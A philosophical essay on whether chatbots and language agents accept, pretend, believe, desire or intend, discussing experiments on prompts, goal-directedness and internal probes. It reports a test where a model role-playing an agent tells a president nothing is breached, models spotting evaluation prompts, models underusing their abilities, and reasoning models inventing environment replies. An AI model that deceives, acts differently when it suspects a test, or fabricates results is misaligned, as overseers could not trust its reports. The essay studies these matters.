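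Alston's notion of acceptance is more demanding than Cohen's, which requires only a policy of using the claim as a premise. For Alston, to accept a doctrine is to regard it as true, and someone who takes no stand on its truth has only adopted a working assumption. He discusses Christians who have doubts about their church's doctrines but accept them, pray regularly and organise their lives around them. He denies that they are engaged in make-believe, because they regard the doctrines as true. By Alston's standard, the lawyer probably does not accept that her client is innocent, and a chatbot that labels 450°F as something it was told to assume does not accept the figure either.

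### Chatbots as characters

In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues suggested describing chatbots as playing characters. Shanahan has since explained that this lets people use everyday psychological words about chatbots fairly freely. We can say that the character thinks cakes bake at 450°F, just as we can say that Hamlet thinks his uncle is a murderer, without implying that the underlying system thinks anything. Shanahan does not think it appropriate to say without qualification that a simple chatbot has beliefs.

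The comparison with an actor fits some prompts very well. Smith and colleagues examined an honesty test whose prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The president asks the agent whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and it described its own rigid posture and steady voice as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues showed it prompts from this test and asked what job the prompt's writer probably had, it very often guessed AI safety researcher. It seldom gave that answer for prompts that real users had written. Most of the models they tried also found the test prompts much less plausible as real instructions.

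So a model can read the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Smith and colleagues treat this evidence as provisional, because asking a model whether a prompt is realistic may make it suspicious. But the novelistic details appeared before anyone had asked. A model playing the agent would not be lying to a president, just as an actor on stage does not lie to the rest of the cast.

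The oven chatbot could also be pretending. If its instructions describe a bakery where everyone uses 450°F, it may write the recipes as lines for a character who works there. Connecting it to an oven could help distinguish pretence from acceptance. If it was pretending, it should write 450°F in the recipe but set the oven to 350°F, because the figure applies only in the story. If it had accepted the figure as a premise for its baking, it should set the oven to 450°F. This experiment works only if the model takes the oven to be real, because a model that suspects a test may treat setting the oven as part of the pretence.

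### A formal definition and a war game

In computer science, Ward and three co-authors (2023) tried to define acceptance without mentioning feelings or choices, as part of a definition of deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates their definition. An agent accepts a proposition φ if it acts as though it were certain that φ is true. It believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. If an agent would act the same way whether it observed φ to be true or false, its behaviour doesn't show what it believes about φ.

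*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition of belief to a war game between two agents, which we can call the garrison and the general. The garrison is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the garrison knows which. The garrison first defends or retreats. The general sees this move, then attacks or holds back.

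The garrison earns 2 points if the general holds back. It also earns 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The general earns 1 point for attacking a weak garrison or for leaving a strong one alone. In the table, the garrison's points come first.

| Garrison | General attacks | General holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
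| Weak, defends | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Suppose the garrison always defends and the general attacks only if it sees a retreat. Then neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. A weak garrison gets 2 points for defending but only 1 for retreating, because a retreat brings an attack. A strong garrison gets 3 points for defending and none for retreating. Both types defend, so the general learns nothing from seeing a defence, and the probability that the garrison is strong remains 0.9. Holding back earns the general 0.9 points on average and attacking earns 0.1, so it holds back.

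In a game where the garrison is weak, the general holds back, as it would have if it had observed that the garrison was strong. If it had observed that the garrison was weak, it would have attacked. By the definition, the general therefore falsely believes that the garrison is strong. Sahbane and colleagues count this as deception because the garrison defends to prevent an attack and does not itself believe that it is strong.

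But the general is only 90% sure that the garrison is strong, and a change in the stakes can change what it believes under the definition without changing this confidence. If the reward for attacking a weak garrison rises from 1 point to 20, and the garrison still defends as before, attacking is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 points on average, against 0.9 for holding back, so the general attacks. It would also have attacked if it had observed that the garrison was weak, and held back if it had observed that the garrison was strong. Under the definition, it now believes that the garrison is weak, although it is still 90% sure that the garrison is strong.

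Bratman's builder is in the same position. He budgets as though he had already seen the highest possible bills, and he would budget differently if he had seen lower ones. By Ward and colleagues' definition, he believes that the costs will be at the top of the range, even though he would bet against it. Their definition of belief therefore includes some of what Bratman calls acceptance.

Their notion of acceptance is broader still. By their definition, a weak garrison that defends as a bluff accepts that it is strong, because it acts as it would if it were certain of its strength. It also accepts that it is weak, because a garrison certain of its weakness would defend too. Accepting both claims in Cohen's sense would require adopting both as premises, which no sensible person would do.

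Ward and colleagues use "acceptance" as a behavioural stand-in for belief, so that anyone can apply it to a machine without first settling whether the machine has a mind. This is a reasonable choice for studying deception, but knowing that an agent satisfies their definition isn't enough to tell whether it believes the claim, accepts it in Cohen's sense or is pretending.

### Is following a system prompt acceptance?

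A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. When a system prompt tells the oven chatbot to assume 450°F and the chatbot does so, its attitude has some of the features that Cohen and Bratman describe. The attitude comes from an instruction rather than from evidence about baking, and it ends with the conversation. If the chatbot also mentions that it was told to use the figure, as Sutradhar and Roger's small model did with its false facts, it treats the figure much as the builder treats his budget.

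People can drop an acceptance when the reason for it is gone, and models can drop at least some of the claims in their prompts. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini one of the prompts from the honesty test, then wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" The model almost always identified itself as Gemini again. This counts against belief, because nobody stops believing something just because they are told they may. It doesn't favour acceptance over pretence, since an actor can also stop on request.

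When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise without convincing evidence or something close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's training). They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. They rejected the possibility that it was just obeying its system prompt, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. But an obedient model might also treat the two prompts differently, because only "Pretend you are Qwen" implies that it is playing a role and may stop.

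Two objections apply even to the prompts that models drop easily. One is that the chatbot may have no standing belief to depart from. The lawyer believes throughout the trial that her client is guilty, and her acceptance is interesting because it differs from that belief. The easiest argument that language models have beliefs of this kind, which Hofweber and colleagues describe, assumes the point in dispute. It says that models seem to know, for example, that Paris is the capital of France, and that knowledge is a kind of belief. But a model's state can be knowledge only if it is a belief.

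The objection is weaker for the oven than for many other prompts. If the chatbot answers 350°F whenever its instructions don't mention the oven temperature, it has at least a stable tendency that the instruction overrides. A prompt that gives the bakery's closing time as six overrides no such tendency, because the chatbot had no view about the closing time. The chatbot has also been given no reason to doubt what it was told, so it is more like a new employee who believes what her manager says. A single system prompt could therefore produce something like acceptance of one sentence and something like belief in another.

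How much the missing belief matters also depends on the account of acceptance. On Cohen's account it doesn't matter, because a person can accept a claim whatever she believes about it. Soter's account requires some state to hold back, though it may be uncertainty instead of a firm belief. On her account, if the chatbot is holding back its usual answer, it should sometimes slip and write 350°F, especially late in a long and demanding task. But it could also slip because it had lost track of the instruction, as Liu and colleagues' agents seem to have done, so an experimenter would need to check that it could still state the instruction when it slipped.

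The other objection is that the chatbot has no choice. Acceptance in Cohen's sense is voluntary, and the lawyer could have turned down the case. Developers train chatbots to follow system prompts, so writing 450°F may be no more of a decision than a trained rat's lever press. Models refuse some instructions, but Smith and colleagues note that refusals range from careful reasoning to a reaction to certain words.

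One of Smith and colleagues' examples looks a little more like weighing an instruction against something else. A user asked Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses, told it to reply with a single letter, and added that the right answer would help build a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that this was a compromise between refusing and obeying. But the explanation broke the instruction to write only a letter and revealed the trick, so if Gemma was making a choice, it did not carry it out very well.

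We can make progress on this objection without settling whether machines have free will. Acceptance depends on whether the chatbot adopts a premise because of the reasons for adopting it. An experimenter could ask it to assume 450°F for an arithmetic exercise, and then for a recipe that a user is about to bake. If it agrees to the first request and objects to the second, and still does so when the experimenter rewords both, it is responding to the premise's purpose. If its answer depends on the wording, or if it writes 450°F for anyone who asks, calling this "acceptance" describes its output but doesn't explain it.

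## Desires, intentions and goals

Desires and intentions are the least disputed examples of attitudes that guide action without being beliefs. The lawyer's assumption that her client is innocent is easy to mistake for a belief, but her desire to win the case is not, because desires have the opposite direction of fit from beliefs. The question about learned agents is therefore whether they have desires or intentions.

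### A desire written in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have desires on most leading theories of what a desire is. Their example is the Smallville agent that planned a Valentine's Day party. They take its desire to be a sentence in its memory with the content "You desire that P".

The inhabitant invited the other residents, which was likely to bring about a party, so it acted as Stalnaker's account of desire requires. An observer would also struggle to explain what connected all its conversations without mentioning the party. Fodor's version of representationalism requires states that have content, cause behaviour and mostly obey the generalisations of everyday psychology, and a sentence in the memory file appears to meet these conditions. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think that desires also direct attention. The Smallville program similarly uses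 an inhabitant's goals to determine whether a new observation deserves attention.

Two theories could give a different answer. According to the hedonic theory, to desire that P is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that P, so an agent that feels nothing desires nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could want to do her duty and take no pleasure in it, and that we could know that visiting aliens wanted things while still wondering whether they were conscious. The second theory is a form of functionalism that defines desire by its role in the science of human thinking. The inhabitant may not have desires in this sense, because its inner workings may be too unlike ours.

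The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on any one theory. But many of these theories require little more of a desire than that it combines with beliefs to produce suitable actions. If that isn't enough, several of them are wrong for the same reason, and their agreement about the party is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The man who turns on radios

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in "a strange functional state" that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. He doesn't do it to hear music or the news, and sees nothing good about a radio being on. The state works with his beliefs as a desire would, so if he believes the kitchen radio is off, he goes to the kitchen to turn it on. Yet it is odd to say he wants the radio on, and odder to say he has a reason to turn it on.

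Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention the case when they discuss which desires make a life go better. They follow Chris Heathwood, who distinguishes a mere disposition to get something from genuine attraction to it. On one account they consider, an agent is genuinely attracted to an action only if it arrived at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals. The party planner's invitations would then qualify, but actions driven by drug addiction or rote habit would not. This doesn't explain what makes an agent attracted to a basic goal, and Quinn's man could reason well about how to reach a radio on a high shelf. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* raises the further possibility that genuine desires have to involve conscious experience, in which case a system without it might have desires but no genuine ones.

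Butlin uses Quinn's case to question whether language agents have desires. In *The Agency in Language Agents* (forthcoming in *Inquiry*, according to PhilPeople), he starts by doubting whether they are even agents, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, he requires desires to involve sensitivity to instrumental value, as he did for reinforcement learners. By this test, a chatbot with no fine-tuning is a borderline case, but the Smallville inhabitants pass because their memories, reflections and lists of goals allow them to learn which actions help. He also thinks that their explicit goals bring them a step closer to desire than animals, whose goals are only implicit in reward signals.

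Butlin thinks an agent can represent a goal without desiring it, so he adds two conditions for desire. One is that the agent must use the goal in practical reasoning, so that its choice of action counts as a success or a failure depending on whether the action serves the goal. A language model's original function is to predict text. When the program prompts the model for the party planner's next action, a pure predictor succeeds by giving a likely continuation of the story, even one in which the planner forgets to invite anyone. Hofweber and colleagues made a parallel argument about belief in purely pre-trained models. Training may also have given the model the function of responding to a stated goal with actions that serve it, but whether it has is an empirical question.

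The other condition is that an agent acquires and modifies its desires through processes that tend to make them cohere. In people, common reward signals shape many different desires, frustration pushes us to revise the ones that conflict, and we endorse some on reflection and repress others. Butlin thinks the Smallville inhabitants fail this condition because their designers fixed their goals, and because they reflect on their memories but not on their goals. Suppose the party planner's backstory had also given it the goal of spending every evening alone. It might notice the conflict and plan around it, but both goals would be in the prompt again the next morning, however often they had conflicted.

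### Are Butlin's conditions made to measure?

Butlin's earlier work is evidence that he didn't choose his conditions just to exclude existing machines. *Why Hunger Is Not a Desire* (2017), published years before Smallville, defends an account of desire based on psychology and neuroscience that separates desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food. Because this account excludes hunger, it doesn't single out machines. Carruthers's *Pleasure and Desire* likewise holds that many philosophers confuse goals with desires of the kind that involve feeling. His distinction depends on pleasure and displeasure, so it supports the claim that having a goal is not enough for having a desire, but it doesn't support either of Butlin's conditions.

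Quinn's case supports the conditions less than one might expect. If the man fetches a chair and replaces a radio's batteries, he is reasoning about means, and he can do it well or badly. He still doesn't seem to want the radio on, and a lack of practical reasoning can't explain why. A lack of coherence is a more promising explanation, because his disposition is unrelated to anything else he cares about. But that describes his mind as it is now, while Butlin's condition concerns how desires come about. A woman might wake from a brain operation with a sudden love of jazz, buy records, rearrange her week around concerts and miss the music when she can't hear it. Brain surgery doesn't tend to make desires cohere, yet she surely wants to hear jazz. The condition is more plausible if it requires only that a desire, whatever caused it, be open to revision by processes that tend to make desires cohere.

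Shea's *Representation and Agency* offers some independent support for this weaker version. Shea argues that an account of agency should include mechanisms that promote coherence, and that better mechanisms make a system more of an agent. This claim is about agency, which Butlin already grants to the Smallville inhabitants. It also makes coherence a matter of degree, and if desire works the same way, the party planner may want its party to some extent.

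On the weaker version, the verdict about Smallville depends on details of the program. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the inhabitants draw general conclusions, including some about their own values, that can affect later plans. A party planner that concluded it preferred solitude might well start to neglect the party. If it didn't, a developer could add a weekly step in which the language model reviewed the list of goals and deleted any that conflicted. It would be surprising if a few lines of code made the difference between wanting a party and not wanting one. Butlin could answer that deleting lines from a list is a poor substitute for a reward system that shapes all of a person's desires together. Reinforcement learning comes closer, since one reward signal can shape all of a model's dispositions, but that signal hasn't shaped a goal that someone types into the prompt afterwards.

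### Intending and predicting

Someone can want to go to a party and also want to stay at home, but she can't sensibly intend to do both, because intending to do something means having settled on doing it.

In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams looks for features typical of intentions in language models, including directive function, planning and commitment. A representation has a directive function if it guides what the system does instead of just tracking how things are. A system plans if its representation of a later action shapes the steps that lead up to it. It is committed if it sticks to the plan and stops considering alternatives. Williams doubts that there is a clear yes or no answer to whether language models have intentions, because a state can have some of these features without the others. He finds current models intention-like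 in some respects but not others.

There is fairly good evidence that models plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers in which models selected a later output before generating the words in between. For example, a model that has just written a line ending in "moon" might represent "spoon" as the end of the next line before it starts writing that line. If an experimenter changed that representation to "June" and the model wrote a different line leading up to "June", the representation would clearly be guiding the output.

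It is harder to say whether the representation is an instruction or a forecast. A language model writes what it predicts, so a forecast about its own next words also helps to bring them about. The forecast therefore resembles both the list that guides Anscombe's shopper and the list on which the detective records what the shopper buys. In *Directive Content* (2020), Butlin points out that we don't know in general what makes a representation an instruction to act rather than a description of the action as valuable.

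To tell an intention from a forecast, an experimenter could insert a few words into the second line that make "spoon" an awkward ending. A model that had only forecast "spoon" should now expect a different ending, while one that intended "spoon" should try to work back to it. By inserting more and more words, the experimenter could also measure how committed the model was. Ideally the model would give up at some point, since sensible people abandon an intention when it is no longer worth the effort.

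*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that these inferred states shape the continuation much as a writer's own intentions would. A model that continues an angry customer's letter may represent the customer's intention to get a refund, and that representation may guide every sentence. The representation would then have a directive function and probably a role in planning, but it wouldn't follow that the model itself intends to get a refund.

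### Which bat?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models lack the intentions needed to mean anything. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is and assumes she is talking about the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helped determine which kind of bat her sentence was about, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

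They extend the point to all words, because the same sounds or marks could belong to any number of languages. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean a car's trunk, so a speaker's intention has to settle which variety of English she is using. That intention is necessary but not enough, since nobody in Toronto can call a car's trunk a "boot" and expect to be understood. They conclude that a system without such intentions produces meaningless strings, although readers can still learn true things from them.

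If the language model's outputs have no meaning, that would weaken Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that the inhabitants of Smallville think in English. A person wrote the party planner's original goal, but the model wrote the planner's reflections and plans. If those plans have no meaning, representationalism gives no reason to treat them as the contents of intentions.

The case that models lack these intentions is less convincing than the case that speakers need them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that training on text alone provides no information about the things words refer to, but this objection is weaker for a model that has also learned from images. They also think the way models learn and process information rules out the necessary attitudes, but an experimenter could investigate this directly for ambiguous words. After a model has written "A bat is stuck in the window", she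 could probe its activations for representations of the animal and the sports equipment, swap one for the other, and see whether the model recommends a wildlife rescuer or a ladder. If the advice changed, this would not show that the model intended to tell anyone anything, but it would show that something inside the model had settled which kind of bat the text was about before any reader interpreted it, which is part of what Sita's intention does.

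### How much of its ability a model uses

A system that serves a goal should use the abilities it has to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* turns this idea into a measure:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is a model's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score the model would achieve if it made full use of its relevant abilities. The measure is 0 for a model that chooses at random and 1 for a model that does as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are poor.

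One of the tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. Random pairs give towers of 14, 16 or 18 cm, averaging 16 cm, so R₀ is 16. Suppose also that the model would average 17.8 cm if it measured as carefully as it could, but it actually averages 17.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17.2 − 16)/(17.8 − 16), or about 0.67.

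To estimate R*, the experimenters measured each model's errors on the smaller task of estimating one block's height. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks asked the models to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with interference from random changes to their actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

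None of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic was fully goal-directed on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Models that scored high on one task tended to score high on the others, which suggests that the measure tracks a fairly stable property. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated ability. These models are now well over a year old, and the experimenters couldn't test reasoning models systematically because those models often made up the environment's replies.

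The results bear on Butlin's practical reasoning condition because they show that models adapt what they do, though imperfectly, to a goal stated in the prompt. They don't measure desire, since Quinn's man could score 1 for turning on radios, and a model could score low because it had a competing goal, such as keeping its answers short, which the paper notes developers may have trained models to do. *Do LLMs have desires* proposes testing desire more directly, by checking whether models put more effort into a task when success would bring about an outcome they say they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tried something similar and found that the quality of the models' work did not match their preferences.

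### Looking for the goal inside a model

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They used 300 random grids in all, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the model attempted each one ten times. In the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% in the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a preference for certain directions.

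They also added keys, some of which had no use.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| Key with no door to open | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | no key |

When the model needed the key, it treated the key as a means to the goal. But in the grids that had a key and no door, 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. This is a little like turning on radios for no reason. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its tendency to move towards the key is more like a habit than a desire.

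Next they looked for a representation of the grid in the model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a fairly powerful probe identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, while a simpler linear probe identified 39.1%. The powerful probe captured walls poorly, but on average it placed the goal less than two squares from its true position. They could therefore test whether moves that were wrong on the real grid made sense given where the model represented the goal, which behaviour alone can't show. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the probe's map.

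That figure probably overstates how many mistakes came from a wrong map. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so some mistakes will happen to be optimal on a map that has the goal in the wrong place. Arghal and colleagues also found that the recovered map usually matched the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did. They suggest this is because the model represents the goal's position only roughly, while the probe had to pick a single square. When they allowed several likely positions, the match improved.

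Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the grid, and 66.5% afterwards. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak comparison, though, because someone who knew only that the goal was far to the right could guess "right" five times and do much better than 0.1%. The model seems to represent at least the general direction of its route, but this is weaker than a plan with definite steps.

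None of this shows that the representations guide the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. The evidence is therefore weaker than for Othello-GPT, where editing the represented board changed the moves. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that the methods researchers use to match internal representations to desires or intentions are too fragile for the purpose unless they are grounded in behaviour. Arghal and colleagues did compare the probe results with behaviour, but they have not shown that changing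 the represented goal reliably sends the model somewhere else.

### Commitment or competence?

On a different proposal, which does not appeal to internal representations, a system has a normative commitment if it keeps performing well as the constraints on it change. A normative commitment is a commitment to a standard that the system's own actions can meet or fail to meet. Suppose a language agent runs a bakery and has to feed 40 guests by noon. When the oven breaks, it makes sandwiches, and when the bread runs out, it orders from another shop. A fixed routine would have failed at the first problem, so the agent's success is good evidence that it is pursuing an outcome rather than just repeating what worked before.

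By this standard, GPT-OSS-20B was committed to reaching the goal square, at least in the easier grids. Arghal and colleagues compared its moves with those of a conventional route-finding program, which calculates a shortest path to any square it is given. That program does perfectly however the walls change, so by the same standard it would have the strongest commitment of all. But it would head just as readily for any other square, so its success shows that it can pursue a goal without showing that it has one of its own.

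The proposal also fails to count commitments that an agent is bad at keeping. Someone can be committed to punctuality and still arrive late whenever her train is cancelled, because she is bad at finding another route. Using the goal-directedness score instead of performance would correct for this, since it compares what an agent does with what it is able to do. But it wouldn't rule out the route-finding program, which would score 1.

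*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* presents the view that systems that succeed at long tasks also tend to want things. The argument is that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to plan everything in advance, so a system that reliably reaches a distant outcome has to keep adjusting its course towards it. A reply in the same discussion is that a system can achieve long-run goals even if the components doing the work don't want them, as seems to happen in corporations. On Stalnaker's account, a robust disposition to bring about an outcome is most of what it takes to desire it, so the proposal would detect an attitude. On Butlin's account, the proposal leaves out how the goal relates to everything else the system pursues.

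The bakery example suggests a way to distinguish competence from commitment in practice. Suppose the agent sends out a cake, receives its final score, and then discovers that the cake contains peanuts and one of the guests is allergic. An experimenter could first check that the agent can write a warning when asked. She could then see whether it sends one unasked, when its instructions don't mention allergies and nothing it does can raise its score. If it doesn't, it was competent at running the bakery but not committed to the guests' safety. If it does, and keeps doing so when warnings take time away from its next order, she has evidence that it applies a standard without being told to. She would still have to rule out that it was only continuing a familiar story about a conscientious baker.

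## The case that belief and desire are enough

An agent that warns a guest about peanuts without being asked might simply believe that the cake contains peanuts and want the guest to stay well. Stranger cases can be described in the same way. Perhaps the oven chatbot believes that cakes bake at 350°F, believes that its instructions call for 450°F, and wants to follow its instructions. If so, we can explain its recipe without mentioning acceptance, pretence or habit.

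The parsimony argument generalises from such examples:

1. We already need beliefs and desires to explain what agents do.
2. We should add another kind of attitude only if it predicts behaviour that beliefs and desires cannot.
3. Nothing that learned agents have done so far requires another kind.
4. So we should credit learned agents with beliefs and desires at most.

The philosopher J. Robert Thompson gives a reason to set a high standard in the second step. He argues that if puzzling behaviour gave us good enough grounds to add one new kind of information-carrying state, the same grounds would justify adding many more. He would rather explain the behaviour with belief and the other kinds of state that philosophers already recognise. This is less strict than the argument above, because supposing is presumably one of the recognised kinds. Someone could therefore follow Thompson, reject alief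 as Mandelbaum does, and still hold that the chatbot is only supposing that cakes bake at 450°F.

The second step also has a weakness. If we may assign any beliefs and desires we like, we can explain any behavior. Someone could say that the visitor on the glass walkway trembles because she wants to tremble. Nobody could prove him wrong, but he could not have predicted the trembling. The argument therefore needs a rule about which beliefs and desires we may assign.

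### Belief as the best prediction

Interpretationists assign beliefs and desires by how well these predict behaviour. In a definition quoted by Smolin and Wilder, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that a system has beliefs and desires exactly when attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, require the predictions to be simple and to stay accurate across many circumstances, including ones that never arise. They stress that very simple creatures could have attitudes in this sense, and that consciousness is not required.

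This rule may let in too much. We can predict a thermometer by supposing that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to say so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish pure interpretationism, on which this would be enough for belief, from versions that add a condition. Dennett's condition is that everyday psychology must explain the system better than physics or engineering does. The expansion of mercury completely explains what the thermometer does, so on this condition the thermometer has no beliefs. The second step of the parsimony argument similarly requires new attitudes to explain an agent better than belief and desire do.

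Goldstein and Lederman also propose a short list of desires for chatbots, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarise in *Where is the Mind?*. In any given conversation, a chatbot tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and pursues whatever goals its prompt sets. If the oven chatbot has those desires and believes that cakes bake at 350°F, it would write 450°F because its prompt asks for it, and would mention where the figure came from because it is honest. It should also object if a user is about to bake a real cake.

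This explains the recipe well, but it is less clear that it explains the chatbot's reasoning. If the chatbot works out an electricity bill from 450°F, it is using a premise that it supposedly disbelieves. An interpretationist can reply that the chatbot believes a conditional, that an oven at 450°F would use a certain amount of electricity, and wants to give the answer the exercise calls for. A defender of acceptance might agree and say that this is what accepting a premise involves. The two would then disagree only about whether acceptance is a separate attitude, and by the rule in the second step it is separate only if it adds a prediction. Soter's account does add one, that the chatbot will occasionally slip back to 350°F.

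### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, avoids positing a new kind of attitude in a different way. His main example is Juliet, who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but often acts and reacts as though they were not. Other philosophers had offered at least three explanations. Rowbottom holds that her belief flips back and forth, and Hunter holds that she believes the races are unequal. Zimmerman holds that she believes they are equal and that something less than belief produces the contrary behaviour, which is close to what Gendler would say. Schwitzgebel thinks that Juliet is in between, so it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are equal or that she doesn't.

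Schwitzgebel treats a less serious case in the paper the same way. A man has a new route to work and would presumably describe it correctly if asked. But he forgets to allow extra time for it, and he persuades his wife to collect the dry cleaning even though the new route passes the shop. We can list what he tends to do and say, and Schwitzgebel sees no need for a further fact about what he really believes.

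On this view, belief is like a personality trait. A woman who is lively with friends and silent at work is somewhat extraverted, and we don't posit a second trait to explain her silence. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, also argues that a difference in inner workings is no reason to posit a separate attitude. Suppose we said that Trina "believes" that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, who has the same dispositions but a different inner architecture, "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and that word would be the most useful of the three.

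Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*" for systems that may not be conscious. Having a belief* requires only certain patterns of behaviour. A language model believes* that P if it says so when asked, relies on P when P is relevant to something else, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions, and continues to do all this until it meets contrary evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27. It then listed the elements correctly and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that the models of that time had no settled belief* on such matters, but probably did believe* that Paris is the capital of France.

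The oven chatbot that answers 350°F but writes 450°F in recipes would be an in-between case. That may be true, but to predict what it will write next, we also need to know which situations bring out which figure. Explanations based on alief, acceptance and patchy training each make a prediction about that, unlike the "in between" label alone. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) also disputes Schwitzgebel's claim that representationalism cannot deal with these cases. A representationalist could say, for instance, that Juliet has two contradictory sentences in her belief box and that different situations call up different ones.

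In-between belief is also different from a middling degree of belief. Someone who was 50% sure that the races were equal would hedge whenever the subject came up, whereas Juliet firmly says they are equal but acts with bias. A single degree of belief can describe the first person but not Juliet, so the difference can be tested for in a machine.

### One number for each case

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder ran a test of this kind. They used three problems in which a model has to act without knowing some yes-or-no fact:

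- whether a patient from a US health survey has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf;
- whether one version of a social science experiment produced a higher average result than the other.

Each problem had 500 cases, and a model answered 16 questions about each case. In three of them, it estimated how likely the fact was, first as a number, then on a five-point scale, and then by choosing among five ranges. In the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the standard to the model, and the other 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each. For example, one prompt might tell the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. Another would say that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third would offer a bet that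 won 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. If z is the model's degree of belief that the patient is sick, the bet gains 4z − (1 − z) points on average, which is positive only when z is above 0.2. For an agent that cares only about averages, all three prompts call for the same decision.

Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single hidden number z for each case could account for all 16 answers. They assumed that the probability a model states varies around z, and that the chance of its taking an action follows the formula

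logit Pr(action) = a + b · logit(z),

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Each decision prompt has its own a and b. The formula requires b to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. In this model, a and b are the closest thing to desires, because together they fix how sure the language model has to be before it acts.

Suppose a Werewolf player is deciding whether to vote someone out, with a = −1.386 and b = 1. She is equally likely to vote either way when a + b · logit(z) is 0, which happens when logit(z) is 1.386. This is ln 4, so her odds are 4 to 1 and her belief is 0.8. If her belief rises to 0.9, logit(z) is ln 9, or 2.197, and a + b · logit(z) is 0.811, which gives a 69% chance that she votes the player out. A larger b makes her vote change more sharply with her belief. With b = 3 and a = −4.159, the switching point is still 0.8,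 but at a belief of 0.9 she votes the player out 92% of the time.

| Belief that the player is a werewolf | Chance of the vote, b = 1 | Chance of the vote, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 2% |
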